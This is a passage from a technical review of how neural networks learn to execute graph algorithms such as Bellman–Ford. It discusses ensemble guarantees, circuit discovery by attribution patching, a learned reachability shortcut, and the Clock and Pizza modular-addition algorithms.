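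Second, the output of a single network varies with its starting parameters. In the same example, the theory gives a standard deviation of 0.10 around the average, nearly eight times the distance between −0.013 and 0. One network would get such a bit wrong about 45% of the time. Averaging K networks divides the standard deviation by √K, so about 560 networks would reduce the error rate to about one in 740. The method therefore needs a large ensemble even for a tiny set of instructions.

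### What the theorem guarantees

For Bellman–Ford, the theorem covers connected graphs without negative edge weights in which no node has more than D neighbours. The network stores distances and node numbers in l bits, so neither the number of nodes nor the length of any path without repeated nodes can exceed 2ˡ − 1, which is 255 for eight bits. Under these conditions, a large enough ensemble of infinitely wide networks executes the whole algorithm without error, with a probability as close to 1 as desired.

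The paper proves similar results for three other algorithms. In message flooding, every node passes on a message until the whole graph has it. The table shows how the requirements grow, leaving out constant factors. Here n is the number of nodes and d is the diameter.

| Algorithm | Training examples | Iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Message flooding | lD² | D²d |
| Breadth-first search | lD³ | n(lD + ld + D²d) |
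| Depth-first search | lD³ | nD(l + D²) |
| Bellman–Ford | lD² | n²(lD + ld + D²d) |

The ensemble grows with the square of the training set size, plus a smaller term that depends on the logarithm of the number of nodes and iterations. With three neighbours per node and eight bits, the paper gives exact counts of 328 instructions for flooding and 8,021 for depth-first search, excluding idle examples. Flooding does not use node numbers, so its 328 instructions work on a graph of any size.

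A more general theorem covers any algorithm in which nodes compute locally and exchange messages in rounds, if their memory and messages are bounded. The proof builds a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, from instructions at each node.

Each iteration ends with exact bits, so inaccuracies do not build up from one pass to the next, which is an advantage over allowing small errors as in Section 4. But this version of Bellman–Ford needs many more iterations because it updates one node at a time and compares numbers bit by bit. On a graph with 200 nodes, three neighbours per node, eight bits and a diameter of 10, the formula in the table gives about 7.8 million iterations, before the constant factor. The parallel version in Section 1 would need at most 199 steps.

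Raising the limit on neighbours, D, also increases the computation required, because the ensemble grows with the fourth power of D. In a complete graph of 200 nodes, every node has 199 neighbours, so the design reserves 39,602 message slots. The path-trained networks of Nerem and colleagues handled complete graphs of this size without such an increase.

### Experiments with flooding and with the formula

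Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues trained ensembles only for message flooding, because the other algorithms needed too much computation. They tested the ensembles on all trees with seven nodes and on every possible message. Accuracy reached 100% once the ensemble was large enough, and longer messages or more neighbours generally required more networks. The theoretical estimate was thousands of networks even with fewer than ten message bits or neighbours, but the trained ensembles succeeded with far fewer. The researchers attribute most of this gap to a conservative step in the calculation, which adds up the chances of failure in every iteration as if failures never overlapped.

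They also replaced the ensemble with the kernel formula and ran each of the four algorithms on 100 random graphs. The graphs had two to seven nodes, at most three neighbours per node and, for Bellman–Ford, edge weights from 0 to 3. Every answer was correct. This is good evidence that the instructions are right, and some evidence that the formula works despite the collisions they cause. It does not show that a feasible number of trained finite networks could execute Bellman–Ford, which nobody has yet tested.

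Another experiment with the formula tested parts of the design by removing or moving them. In complete graphs of 3 to 15 nodes, one node had to receive a three-bit message from the others. The full design succeeded at every size. Accuracy fell as the graphs grew, or was zero at every size, when the design had no encoder, had no rounding step, or rounded after adding the messages instead of before.

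### Supervising each step on ordinary graphs

A less restrictive method is to train on whole graphs but give the correct values after every step of the algorithm. Veličković and colleagues did this in the 2019 study described in Section 1. At each step of Bellman–Ford, their network predicted every node's new distance and predecessor, which is the previous node on the shortest route found so far. The same network also learned breadth-first search by predicting which nodes the search had reached by each step. Another output predicted when to stop.

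They also trained versions of the maximum-taking network without some of these targets. The table gives the percentage of correct predecessors:

| Training targets | 20 nodes, average over steps | 20 nodes, final | 50 nodes, final | 100 nodes, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, both algorithms | 97.1 | 96.8 | 93.9 | 88.8 |
| Every step, Bellman–Ford only | 82.4 | 78.3 | 77.5 | 81.1 |
| Predecessors only, no intermediate outputs | 79.0 | 95.6 | 85.9 | 78.8 |

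On graphs of 20 nodes, the network in the last row predicted the final answer almost as well as the one in the first row, but its intermediate predictions matched Bellman–Ford much less often. It seems to have reached the same answers through a different sequence of intermediate results, which only training without step targets could reveal. On graphs of 100 nodes, it was ten percentage points worse than the first-row network at predicting the final answer.

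The second row complicates the case for supervising steps. With Bellman–Ford alone, step targets gave worse final answers than no step targets at 20 and 50 nodes, and only slightly better ones at 100. The large improvement came when the network learned breadth-first search at the same time. Each test size had only 35 graphs, so the small difference at 100 nodes may be due to chance, but the 17-point difference at 20 nodes is less likely to be.

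Step targets can expose errors that cancel out by the last step. For example, a target after the first layer would rule out the two-layer network of Section 3 that doubles every distance and then compensates. But step targets still depend on graphs that separate the rival rules. On graphs whose weights are all 1, edge counting would still pass, and so would the reachability shortcut that He and colleagues found. The shortcut would pass because breadth-first search and Bellman–Ford both advance one edge per step, so a node's distance first falls below β at the same step that the search reaches it.

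Later work trained networks on smaller operations. In 2025, Back de Luca and colleagues trained ordinary feedforward networks on binary instructions and proved that the networks could execute them exactly. Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues point out that such a network needs the whole graph as input, so the number of instructions grows at least in proportion to the number of nodes. In their graph version, all nodes share one set of instructions. This set also grows, because larger graphs need longer node numbers, but only with the logarithm of the number of nodes.

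### How much is left for the network to find

A network trained only on final answers can learn any method that produces them. The transformers that Saparov and colleagues trained this way learned path merging. Targets that followed breadth-first search one edge at a time would have penalized path merging, because its search range can double in every layer. Researchers who want to know which algorithm a network tends to learn therefore have to leave the steps out of the training targets and work out afterwards what it learned.

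The path instances in Section 3 leave the network less freedom, but it still has to learn from numerical answers that it should add a distance to an edge weight. It could fail to learn this, as the unpenalized networks in Section 4 partly did.

The designer of the instructions has already divided the algorithm into operations, ordered them with flags and specified the result of each. The encoder identifies which instructions match, so the network only has to store their outputs and combine them. A single linear layer that fitted the training examples exactly could do this more easily, without an ensemble or any limit on collisions. Its output would be positive for every bit that a matching instruction switches on and exactly 0 for all the others. The theorem's main contribution is to show that wide ReLU networks trained by gradient descent can also do it, even though their outputs for combined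 instructions are not simple sums.

The method would work equally well with a faulty algorithm. If the designer swapped the outputs in the second and third rows of the comparison table, the network would keep the larger of two distances, and the proof that it executes its instructions exactly would still hold. Success therefore shows that the network can store and carry out its instructions, but gives little evidence about whether it would have learned Bellman–Ford from graphs and distances alone. This doesn't matter to a designer who already knows the algorithm and needs it executed without error.

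## Checking which computation the trained network performs

A network trained on path instances is given only the correct distances, so researchers have to find out afterwards how it computes them. One research group did this with MINAR, its method for finding circuits in graph networks. The group first repeated the two-step training of Nerem and colleagues on a network of the same size. It used an L1 penalty coefficient of 0.001 and trained for 20,000 epochs, each consisting of one update on the whole training set.

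### Testing on unfamiliar graphs

The easiest check is to test the network on graphs that differ from the training set in as many ways as possible. The training graphs had at most six nodes, and nearly all were paths. The test set had 300 graphs with random edge weights. It included cycles of three and four nodes, complete graphs and random graphs of 5 to 200 nodes, and trees in which each parent has two or three children. The cycles and complete graphs contain competing routes, and the trees contain nodes that cannot be reached in two steps.

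The test error is based on this quantity, for every node within two edges of the source:

|1 − correct distance / network's output|

The trained network had a mean squared error of 0.0001 on the training graphs and a test error of 0.0578. Nerem and colleagues reached 0.006 with the same layer sizes, but their test set was somewhat different, so the gap is hard to interpret. The printed error formula also sums over the nodes of each graph and averages only over the graphs, so 0.0578 may be the total for a whole graph rather than the error at a typical node.

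Leaving out the unreached nodes avoids a problem from Section 4, where the score on sparse graphs mostly measured whether the network left β unchanged. But the formula never counts an overestimate as an error of more than 1, while it sets no limit for underestimates. If the correct distance is 2, an output of 1,000 counts as an error of 0.998, and an output of 0.001 counts as 1,999.

A test like this can reject many faulty networks. For example, the network in Section 3 that tripled every edge weight in its first layer fitted the core training set, but it would fail on the cycles of four nodes. However, the test cannot distinguish between two computations that agree on all 300 graphs, so the researcher has to examine the network's internals to tell them apart.

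### Pairing each graph with a corrupted copy

To see which connections matter, He and colleagues ran the network twice on each test graph. The clean run used the normal inputs. The corrupted run used the same nodes and edges but set every edge weight to 0 and swapped the starting values, so that the source had β = 1,000 and all other nodes had 0.

For a path with weights 2 and 3, the two runs are:

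| | Edge weights | Starting values | Correct values after two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2, 3 | 0, 1,000, 1,000 | 0, 2, 5 |
| Corrupted | 0, 0 | 1,000, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A correct network outputs 0 at every node in the corrupted copy of any connected graph, because every node except the source already has the value 0 and the source receives 0 from a neighbour. The difference between the clean and corrupted outputs at a node is therefore that node's full distance. Because the two graphs have the same structure, the researcher can directly compare each neuron's clean and corrupted activations at every node.

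The choice of corruption determines which connections the method can find. If the corrupted copy changed the edge weights but kept the starting values, the connections that bring the starting values into the first layer would carry the same numbers in both runs. They would appear to have no effect, although the network cannot compute distances without them. Similarly, changing only the starting values would hide the connections that carry the edge weights.

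Language model researchers make similar pairs by replacing a name or a number in a sentence, which changes the answer but not the sentence structure. Making these pairs is harder when the behaviour they are studying is only part of a larger task. Here the network has one task, and the inputs that define it are known.

### Scoring each connection

Activation patching measures a connection's effect directly. The researcher removes the connection from the clean run, or makes it carry its corrupted value, and records how much the output changes. This takes a separate run for each connection on each graph. The Bellman–Ford network has 18,240 connections, so 300 graphs would require about 5.5 million runs.

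Attribution patching estimates all these changes at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to the connections of language models, using two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of inputs. He and colleagues give the score of the connection from neuron i to neuron j as:

score(i, j) = (zᵢ′ − zᵢ) × ∂L/∂ψⱼ

zᵢ and zᵢ′ are the activations of neuron i in the clean and corrupted runs. L is the loss between the network's two outputs, which is the squared difference when the outputs are distances. The last factor is the slope of L with respect to ψⱼ, the output of neuron j. Multiplying the change in activation by this slope gives the usual linear estimate of the change's effect on L. A single backward pass gives the slope for every neuron.

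For a connection between two single neurons, the estimate should also include its weight, because neuron j receives the change multiplied by that weight. The printed formula does not show this factor, so taken literally, it could give a high score to a connection of weight 0.

A graph network uses each connection at least once at every node, so each connection gets many scores per graph. MINAR averages these scores over the nodes, then over all pairs of graphs, and only then takes the absolute value, so positive and negative scores can cancel. A connection that scores 10 on half the graphs and −10 on the other half would end with a score of 0.

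A small example shows how accurate the estimate is. Suppose the output is the sum of a neighbour's value, 3, and an edge weight, 5. Both are 0 in the corrupted run, and both connections have weight 1. The outputs are then 8 and 0, so L is 64.

| Method | Score for the edge weight | Score for the neighbour's value |
|---|---|---|
| Patching one connection at a time | 25 | 9 |
| Attribution with one slope | 80 | 48 |
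| Attribution with the average of 20 slopes | 38 | 22.8 |

Patching the edge weight lowers the output from its clean value of 8 to 3, a squared difference of 25. For a single slope, the formula multiplies the changes of 5 and 3 by 2 × 8 = 16. The three methods give quite different numbers, but all rank the edge weight first.

The last row uses integrated gradients, which He and colleagues also tried. This version averages the slopes at 20 evenly spaced points between the corrupted and clean inputs. The two scores then add up to 60.8, close to the true difference of 64, and using more points would bring the sum closer. This takes about 20 times as much computation.

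Averaging also helps when the loss is flat at the clean input. *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains that a single slope underrates a connection in this case. Min aggregation often causes this flatness. If two neighbours send messages of 4 and 6, a small change to the 6 doesn't affect the minimum, so its slope is 0. In the corrupted run, that neighbour might send 0 and determine the result. The average would include this effect because the slope is nonzero at some points between the clean and corrupted inputs.

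Scores can also vary between inputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) measured the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on one task. The standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean, and gradient estimates added more noise. With that much variation, an average over 300 independent pairs would have a standard error of about 3% of the mean (0.5/√300 = 0.029). That is precise enough to tell strong connections from weak ones, but not to rank connections with nearly equal scores.

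### Joining the connections into paths

A list of the highest-scoring connections need not form a working network. It might include a connection into a neuron but none out of it. MINAR avoids this by adding complete paths from an input to an output:

1. Sort the connections by score.
2. Take the highest-scoring connection that is not yet in the circuit.
3. Among all the paths that run through it from an input to an output, find the one with the highest total score, and add the whole path.
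4. Repeat until the circuit includes the chosen number of top connections.

Finding the best path is fast because information flows through the network in only one direction. The time to find each path is proportional to the number of neurons and connections.

Three paths are enough for two steps of Bellman–Ford. The first carries the starting value through four connections in each of the two layers, eight in total. The other two carry the edge weight into the message function, one in each layer, and each adds one connection before joining the first path. This gives ten connections, the minimum calculated in Section 4.

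MINAR found a circuit of exactly this size in the trained network, whether the scores came from one slope or from 20. Ranking the connections by weight size, without any corrupted runs, also found it. A fourth method, which takes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, needed 12 connections. This network was an easy case because the L1 penalty had already removed nearly everything else, and the large weights that remained were the circuit. Ranking by weight would be less useful in a network that performs several tasks, because it gives the same circuit for all of them.

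### Running the circuit alone and removing it

He and colleagues then tested whether the circuit was sufficient by running only its ten connections as a network, and whether it was necessary by removing those ten and keeping the other 18,230.

| Connections in use | Test error |
|---|---|
| All 18,240 | 0.0578 |
| The 10 in the circuit | 0.0545 |
| The other 18,230 | 21,870.68 |

The circuit alone is slightly more accurate than the full network, so the other connections contribute only a little noise. Without the circuit, the network no longer computes distances. The size of the error without the circuit is less meaningful than it seems, because the error formula divides by the network's output, and an output close to 0 at a few nodes is enough to produce an error in the thousands.

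These tests are needed even when a circuit has the expected shape, because it can contain nearly all the right parts and still lack one connection that the others depend on. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) compared automatically found circuits in a language model with circuits that researchers had worked out by hand. In a task where the model has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, the smallest automatic circuit with at least 90% of the hand-found components reproduced none of the model's behaviour when run alone. In a task about comparing numbers, the equivalent circuit reproduced 51% of the model's behaviour.

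Passing both tests does not prove that the circuit computes Bellman–Ford either. The faulty network that triples the first layer's edge weights also uses ten connections, and removing them would destroy its output in the same way. The circuit's low error on graphs where the tripled weights would matter rules out this fault. A more direct check is to multiply the weights along the paths, which gives the three coefficients of Section 4. All three should be close to 1. The researcher should also confirm that the neurons' constant terms are close to 0, since the count of ten covers only connections.

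Writing out the formula also shows what the ten-connection circuit computes on inputs outside the test set. If the circuit's weights are positive and its constants are 0, the formula holds for every input, and the error bound of Section 4 follows from the coefficients. Whether the circuit matches the full network on those inputs still depends on how little the other 18,230 connections affect the output. According to *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), most methods for finding circuits don't guarantee that the circuit will keep matching the full network, and even small changes to the input can break the match.

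Four more training runs from different starting parameters produced circuits that compute the same function. The circuits used different neurons, as expected, because the 64 units in a hidden layer are interchangeable before training. The shared function suggests that the training set and the penalty determine the result, rather than lucky starting parameters. But five runs are a small sample. Even if each run had a one-in-five chance of failing, all five would succeed about a third of the time.

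### Pruning after the network generalizes

The circuit took longer to form than the network's good test score. The full network generalized after about 1,000 epochs, at almost the same time as the training loss levelled off. At that point the ten connections of the final circuit did not yet work on their own. He and colleagues extracted the circuits that did:

| Epoch | Connections in the circuit | Test error of the circuit |
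|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 73 | 0.0578 |
| 2,000 | 31 | 0.0565 |
| By 3,000 | 10 | close to its final value |

A network's outputs can be correct at epoch 1,000 even if its final ten connections are not, because it may spread one calculation over several units. For example, two units might each supply half of every distance, so neither would give the correct distance alone. The L1 penalty favours a single unit (Section 4), so further training moves the calculation into one of them and shrinks the other to zero.

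The training also used weight decay, which shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each update. With the settings He and colleagues report, this fraction is 0.00001, so weight decay alone would shrink an unused parameter by only about 3% in 3,000 epochs. The L1 penalty must therefore have caused most of the pruning.

Other researchers have found networks that form a poor rule early in training, alongside a good one, and lose the poor rule later. He and colleagues instead report that the 63 extra connections at epoch 1,000 were part of the correct computation, which the penalty condensed without replacing. Their evidence is that the larger circuit generalized as well as the full network, while the ten final connections alone did not.

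A researcher who stops training and runs the check at the first good test score will probably find a large, untidy circuit, and could wrongly conclude that the network has learned something other than Bellman–Ford. The L0 guarantee, which requires exactly ten non-zero parameters, would not apply to such a network either. Training for another 2,000 epochs barely improves the test score but makes the computation readable.

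### A learned minimum

An earlier version of the experiment used the Section 3 graphs without self-links. On these graphs, the update function has to take the smaller of the node's old value and the smallest candidate value from its neighbours, and nothing in the architecture computes this second minimum.

The trained network had a test error of 0.0642. MINAR found a circuit of 17 connections with an error of 0.0599, and the weights showed how the first layer makes the comparison. If a is the best offer from the neighbours and b is the node's old value, it uses the identity

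min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b)

If a = 7 and b = 3, the right-hand side is 7 − ReLU(4) = 7 − 4 = 3. If a = 3 and b = 7, it is 3 − ReLU(−4) = 3 − 0 = 3. The ReLU term subtracts the excess when the neighbours' value, a, is larger than b, and subtracts nothing otherwise.

The network implements this only approximately. One unit in the first update function computes:

0.9620 × ReLU( 0.5905 × a − 0.6102 × b )

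The two coefficients inside the ReLU should be equal, but the second is 3.3% larger, so the correction begins when a exceeds 1.033 × b rather than b. For an old value b = 100 and an offer a = 102, the unit outputs 0, and the node's value becomes 102 instead of staying at 100. For a = 7 and b = 3, the unit outputs 2.22. If the later connections rescale this output so that a cancels, the result is 1.033 × 3 = 3.10 instead of 3. Errors of this size are consistent with a network that is accurate but not exact.

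Finding the minimum is better evidence for MINAR than finding the ten-connection circuit, because the theory had predicted that circuit, while the minimum was not on any list of parts the network had to learn. The full network again generalized early, but the smaller circuit took much longer to emerge. At epoch 10,000 a circuit of 20 connections carried out the task, and the final 17 did not work alone until about epoch 18,000. Some of the connections that disappeared in between had helped compute the same minimum.

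### A shortcut for reachability

So far the network had learned what the training set was designed to teach. He and colleagues then added the reachability task, in which the network also had to report whether each node is reachable from the source within two steps. The source mark described in Section 3 served as a second input. Two steps of breadth-first search would spread this mark to every node within two edges of the source.

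They kept the same training graphs. About 91% of the training nodes and 82% of the test nodes counted as reachable, so they weighted the two classes equally in the loss. They also multiplied the reachability loss by 25, because the other terms would otherwise have dominated it.

The network was right about every node in the test set. MINAR then found a circuit of 11 connections out of 18,432:

| Connections in use | Test error for distances | Accuracy for reachability |
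|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0.0519 | 100% |
| The 11 in the circuit | 0.0499 | 98.31% |
| All the others | 58,038.17 | 81.98% |

Without the circuit, the network labels every node as reachable, which is correct for 81.98% of them. The 11 connections therefore pass both tests, but less clearly than before. If all the circuit's errors fell on unreachable nodes, it would mislabel about 9% of them (1.69/18.02), so other connections in the full network must also contribute.

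Ten of the 11 connections are needed for distances. That leaves only one for reachability, and it leads from the distance calculation to the second output:

reachability score = −0.2927 × h + 2.6463

Here h is the value of a unit that represents the node's distance in the last update function. The network outputs "reachable" when the score is positive, which happens when h is below 2.6463/0.2927 = 9.04. A node with h = 2 scores 2.06. An unreached node, where h is in the hundreds or more, has a large negative score. The circuit never uses the source mark and runs no search of its own. Four more runs produced circuits that do the same thing with different neurons.

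The sparsity penalty, which helped to isolate the distance step, probably also encouraged the network to reuse that step for reachability. This shortcut needs one connection, whereas a separate search would need its own path from the source mark to the second output, with at least eight connections across the two layers. Nothing in the training examples favoured the separate search.

Necessity and sufficiency tests are not designed to expose this kind of reuse. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) propose two further criteria. A circuit should be consistent, meaning that every example of a task uses mostly the same parts, and specific, meaning that the circuits of unrelated tasks use different parts. They measured both in five language models on six tasks. For circuits of attention heads and whole feedforward blocks found with integrated gradients, removing a task's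 own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Circuits of single neurons were more specific, but examples of the same task shared a median of only 3.9% of their neurons.

A researcher who expected the two-task graph network to run two separate algorithms could have learned from a specificity test, without reading any weights, that the tasks share a mechanism. Removing the ten distance connections would also cut off the reachability output from its only source of information in the circuit. A shared circuit is a reasonable design here, since both algorithms advance one edge per step. The output formula is still needed to identify the shared mechanism.

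### Examples that would separate the two rules

He and colleagues observe that even a large test set of unfamiliar graphs did not reveal the shortcut. Whether any graph could have revealed it while β was always 1,000 depends on the network's threshold. If the threshold was just below β, no valid graph would expose the shortcut, because a node's distance falls below β exactly when the search reaches the node, as Section 5 noted.

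The learned threshold is much lower, so a long edge should be enough to cross it. Suppose a graph has one edge of weight 500 and β = 1,000. The second node is reachable at distance 500. Unless h is less than about a fiftieth of the distance, h will exceed 9.04, and the network will output the correct distance but classify the node as unreachable. Nerem and colleagues' guarantee covers the distance on this graph, since the edge weights add up to less than β, but it does not cover the reachability output. The perfect test score implies that no reachable node in the test set was far enough from the source to cross the threshold.

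The following examples, which He and colleagues did not test, are inferred from the output formula and the definitions of the two tasks. Each graph is a path, and the network runs for two steps.

| Edge weights | Starting distances | Source mark | Correct reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0, 1,000 | First node | Yes, yes |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 20, 20, 20 | First node | Yes, yes, yes, no |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | Last node | No, yes, yes, yes |

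The single edge should expose the threshold that this network learned, but a different run might learn a threshold of 700 and pass. Adding the path with β = 20 rules out every fixed threshold, because the network must classify a value of 500 as "reachable" and a value of 20 as "not reachable". In training, a weight of 30 would be better than 500. A 1% error on a distance of 500 adds 25 to the squared error, compared with 0.0004 on a distance of 2, so the long edge would dominate the loss.

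Varying β does not exclude other rules that use only distances. For example, the network could keep a copy of each starting value and call a node reachable if its value has fallen. The path with the mark on its last node excludes all such rules because it gives the distance and reachability tasks different sources. After two steps the distances are 0, 1, 2 and 1,000, and any rule that uses only these would give the same answers wherever the mark is. Moving the mark from the first node to the last changes the correct answers, so the network has to use the mark.

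The starting states of the two tasks must also match. Many of the training paths start at step one of Bellman–Ford, when the source's neighbour already has its distance. After two more steps, the distances extend three edges from the source. If the mark begins only at the source, a two-step search extends two edges and leaves the last node of a four-node path unmarked. Labelling that node "reachable" would match the shortcut's output and not the search's, so the network would be trained on the wrong rule.

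He et al. define the mark as 1 at the source and 0 elsewhere, but do not say whether they moved it forward on these paths. If they did, no node in the training graphs they describe would be unreachable after two steps. If they did not, and used the search to label the nodes, about a fifth of the nodes would be unreachable. They report 8.8%, which matches neither case. Anyone who repeats the experiment should advance the distances and the marks by the same number of steps and check every label by hand.

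A researcher can also test a network that has already been trained by moving the source mark in the existing test graphs, leaving the distances unchanged, and checking whether the reachability answers change. The 11-connection circuit would give the same answers, since it does not use the mark. If some of the full network's answers changed, the connections outside the circuit would be using the mark, which might also explain why the full network is 1.69 percentage points more accurate than the circuit.

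## What a result from a small designed set does not show

In Section 6, a network learned two Bellman–Ford steps from about 40 small graphs, and all five training runs produced circuits with the same function. This is good evidence about one architecture with one penalty and one training set. It does not settle what the network would learn from ordinary data, whether other networks would learn the same algorithm, how far an explanation holds on untested inputs, or how language models work. Other experiments provide evidence on each of these questions.

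### From designed graphs to random ones

He and colleagues also trained a network on seven tasks at once, using 10,000 ordinary random graphs of 4 to 16 nodes for each task. Three of the tasks were Bellman–Ford and Dijkstra's algorithm, which both find shortest paths, and Prim's algorithm, which finds the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects a whole graph. The others were breadth-first search, depth-first search, and finding articulation points and bridges, which are the nodes and edges whose removal would disconnect the graph. Each task had its own input and output layers, but all seven shared a two-layer graph network with 99,712 connections, which ran repeatedly.

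For five of the tasks, the correct answer at each node was its predecessor on the route or tree. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new random graphs:

| Task | 16 nodes | 80 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.90 | 98.25 |
| Depth-first search | 70.73 | 36.42 |
| Dijkstra | 93.37 | 81.50 |
| Prim | 81.15 | 48.18 |
| Bellman–Ford | 93.75 | 82.55 |
| Articulation points | 94.63 | 97.42 |
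| Bridges | 78.68 | 88.22 |

In the Bellman–Ford task, the network predicted the wrong predecessor for more than one node in six on the larger graphs. If these errors were independent, tracing a three-edge route back to the source would succeed only 56% of the time. The larger graphs also do little to test long routes, because the typical number of edges between two nodes rises only from about 1.7 to 2.0 as the graphs grow from 16 to 80 nodes, by the estimate in Section 2.

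The scores for articulation points and bridges went up, probably because both are rarer in larger graphs of this type. About 5% of nodes are articulation points at 80 nodes, compared with nearly 20% at 16, as roughly estimated from the number of nodes with only one neighbour. Answering "no" for every node would then score about 95% on the larger graphs, so the network's 97.42% is only a small improvement over that.

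This network was much less sparse than the one trained on paths. He and colleagues built circuits around up to 3,000 of the highest-scoring connections. They judged each circuit by the share of the network's answers that change when it is removed and the share that stay the same when it runs alone. They combined the two shares into one score using the harmonic mean, so 0.9 and 0.6 give 0.72. (The printed formulas reverse the comparisons, but the text makes the intended meaning clear.) For most tasks, circuits chosen by slope-based scores did better than those chosen by weight size.

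Both shares compare the circuit with the network, and neither uses the correct answers. On 16-node graphs, the network's depth-first answers are wrong for 29% of the nodes. A circuit that reproduced all of the network's answers, including the wrong ones, would explain the network well, but calling it a circuit for depth-first search would be misleading.

He and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the total absolute weight of their shared connections by the total for all connections in either circuit. With the top 500 connections for each task, the circuits for Dijkstra, Prim and Bellman–Ford overlapped strongly, as did those for depth-first search, articulation points and bridges. He and colleagues suggest that this overlap may explain why training on related tasks together improves performance, as in the experiments of Veličković and colleagues.

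Part of the overlap could have simpler causes. The corrupted graphs for Dijkstra, Prim and Bellman–Ford all remove the same three inputs: the source mark, the edge weights and a position number for each node. Any connections that carry those inputs would score highly in all three tasks. The Dijkstra and Bellman–Ford tasks also have the same inputs and final outputs. Unless training supervises the intermediate steps, nothing in the data distinguishes the two algorithms, so the name of the task does not show which one the network runs.

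It would be easy to blame the random data for the lower accuracy and the larger circuits, but many other things changed as well:

| | Designed set | Seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Training graphs | About 40, with at most 6 nodes | 10,000 per task, with 4 to 16 nodes |
| Correct answers | Distances | Predecessors or yes-or-no labels |
| Aggregation | Minimum | Maximum |
| L1 coefficient | 0.001 throughout | Rises from 0 to 0.001 |
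| Learning rate | 0.001 | Falls from 0.001 to 0.00001 |
| Parameter updates | 20,000 | About 31,000 |
| Connections | 18,240 | 99,712 in the shared part |

A network with maximum aggregation can still find the smallest distance, for example by storing a large constant minus each distance, but it has to learn to do this because the minimum is no longer built in. The penalty was also strongest when the learning rate was lowest, which made the penalty less able to remove connections.

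A fair comparison with random graphs would keep the designed experiment's architecture, penalty and distance targets and change only the graphs. The formula for the sparse two-layer network in Section 4 suggests one way random graphs could fail to teach the algorithm. All three coefficients in the formula should be 1. But if every graph starts at step zero, where the source's value is 0, the coefficient of the starting value has no effect on any node the network reaches. With a coefficient of 0.5 and a large β, the network would still be right at all those nodes, however many random graphs it was trained on, but it would give wrong distances when run again on its own output. Starting some graphs partway through the algorithm would expose the error. Including unreached nodes in the loss would also expose it, because the network would turn β into β/2.

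### One task, several algorithms

Networks trained on the same data can also learn different algorithms. The best-known example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour dial. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add numbers from 0 to 58, wrapping around at 59 instead of 12. They reported two algorithms, both of which begin by arranging the numbers in a circle.

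Earlier researchers had found the Clock algorithm, which adds angles. On a 12-hour dial, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their sum is 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. This calculation requires multiplication, which the transformer's attention can perform.

The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the dial and finds the answer from its direction. It requires only absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily. It fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, because their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. On the 12-hour dial, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10.

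The two algorithms give a candidate answer c these scores:

Clock: cos( w(a + b − c) )

Pizza: |cos( w(a − b)/2 )| × cos( w(a + b − c) )

Here a and b are the two inputs, and w sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. At the correct answer, the Clock score is always 1, but the Pizza score depends on how far apart a and b are. If the 59 numbers go round the circle in order, the Pizza score is almost 1 for neighbouring numbers and 0.03 for the pairs closest to opposite.

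Zhong and colleagues found this dependence on distance in a transformer with constant attention, which gives every position the same weight. When they isolated one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the transformer's scores and the Clock formula explained 75%. The transformer was 32.8% accurate with only one circle and 91.4% accurate with three, which order the numbers differently and so fail on different pairs. A transformer with ordinary learned attention was 100% accurate with three circles, and its scores did not show the same dependence on distance.

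"The Clock and the Pizza" trained networks of different widths on modular addition, mixing constant and learned attention in varying proportions. All the networks in the comparison reached 100% accuracy on held-out sums, but they learned different algorithms. Mostly constant attention led to the Pizza algorithm and mostly learned attention to the Clock algorithm, and wider networks needed a larger share of learned attention to learn Clock. Only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and the figure was between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. The paper left the other networks' methods for future study.

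No training set could have distinguished between these methods, because they give the same answers to all 3,481 possible questions. A researcher has to rely on the architecture, the penalty or an analysis of the network's internal values to choose between such methods.

Later work disputes that Clock and Pizza are different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders under several divisors. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) analysed whole groups of neurons together, including those in two of the networks Zhong and colleagues trained. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in a group's inputs. Plotted in those dimensions,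 the inputs formed the disc of midpoints expected from Pizza, even in the Clock network.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then trained 703 networks, or 703 for each of four architectures according to the appendix, and recorded which pairs of numbers activated each neuron most strongly. On a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the networks with constant and learned attention were only 0.02 apart. They differed from a simpler network that adds its two inputs by 0.10 and 0.12. The fourth architecture receives the two inputs side by side, and its neurons formed a torus, the surface of a ring. The researchers count this as the same family of solutions because flattening the torus in the right way produces the disc.

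The disc in the original Clock network is strong evidence against the first description of that network, but by itself it does not explain why the Clock and Pizza networks responded differently to changes in their inputs. The Pizza network's scores responded almost identically to changes in either input, with a similarity of 99%, compared with 33% for the Clock network. The disagreement is also partly about how much detail an algorithm's name should convey. Two networks can both combine several circles to find a remainder but process each circle differently, so it is hard to assess a claim that networks learn "the same algorithm" without knowing which differences are being ignored.

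The five Bellman–Ford runs varied only the starting parameters, so they do not show the effects of architecture. He and colleagues had already seen one such effect when removing the self-links led to a 17-connection circuit with a learned minimum.

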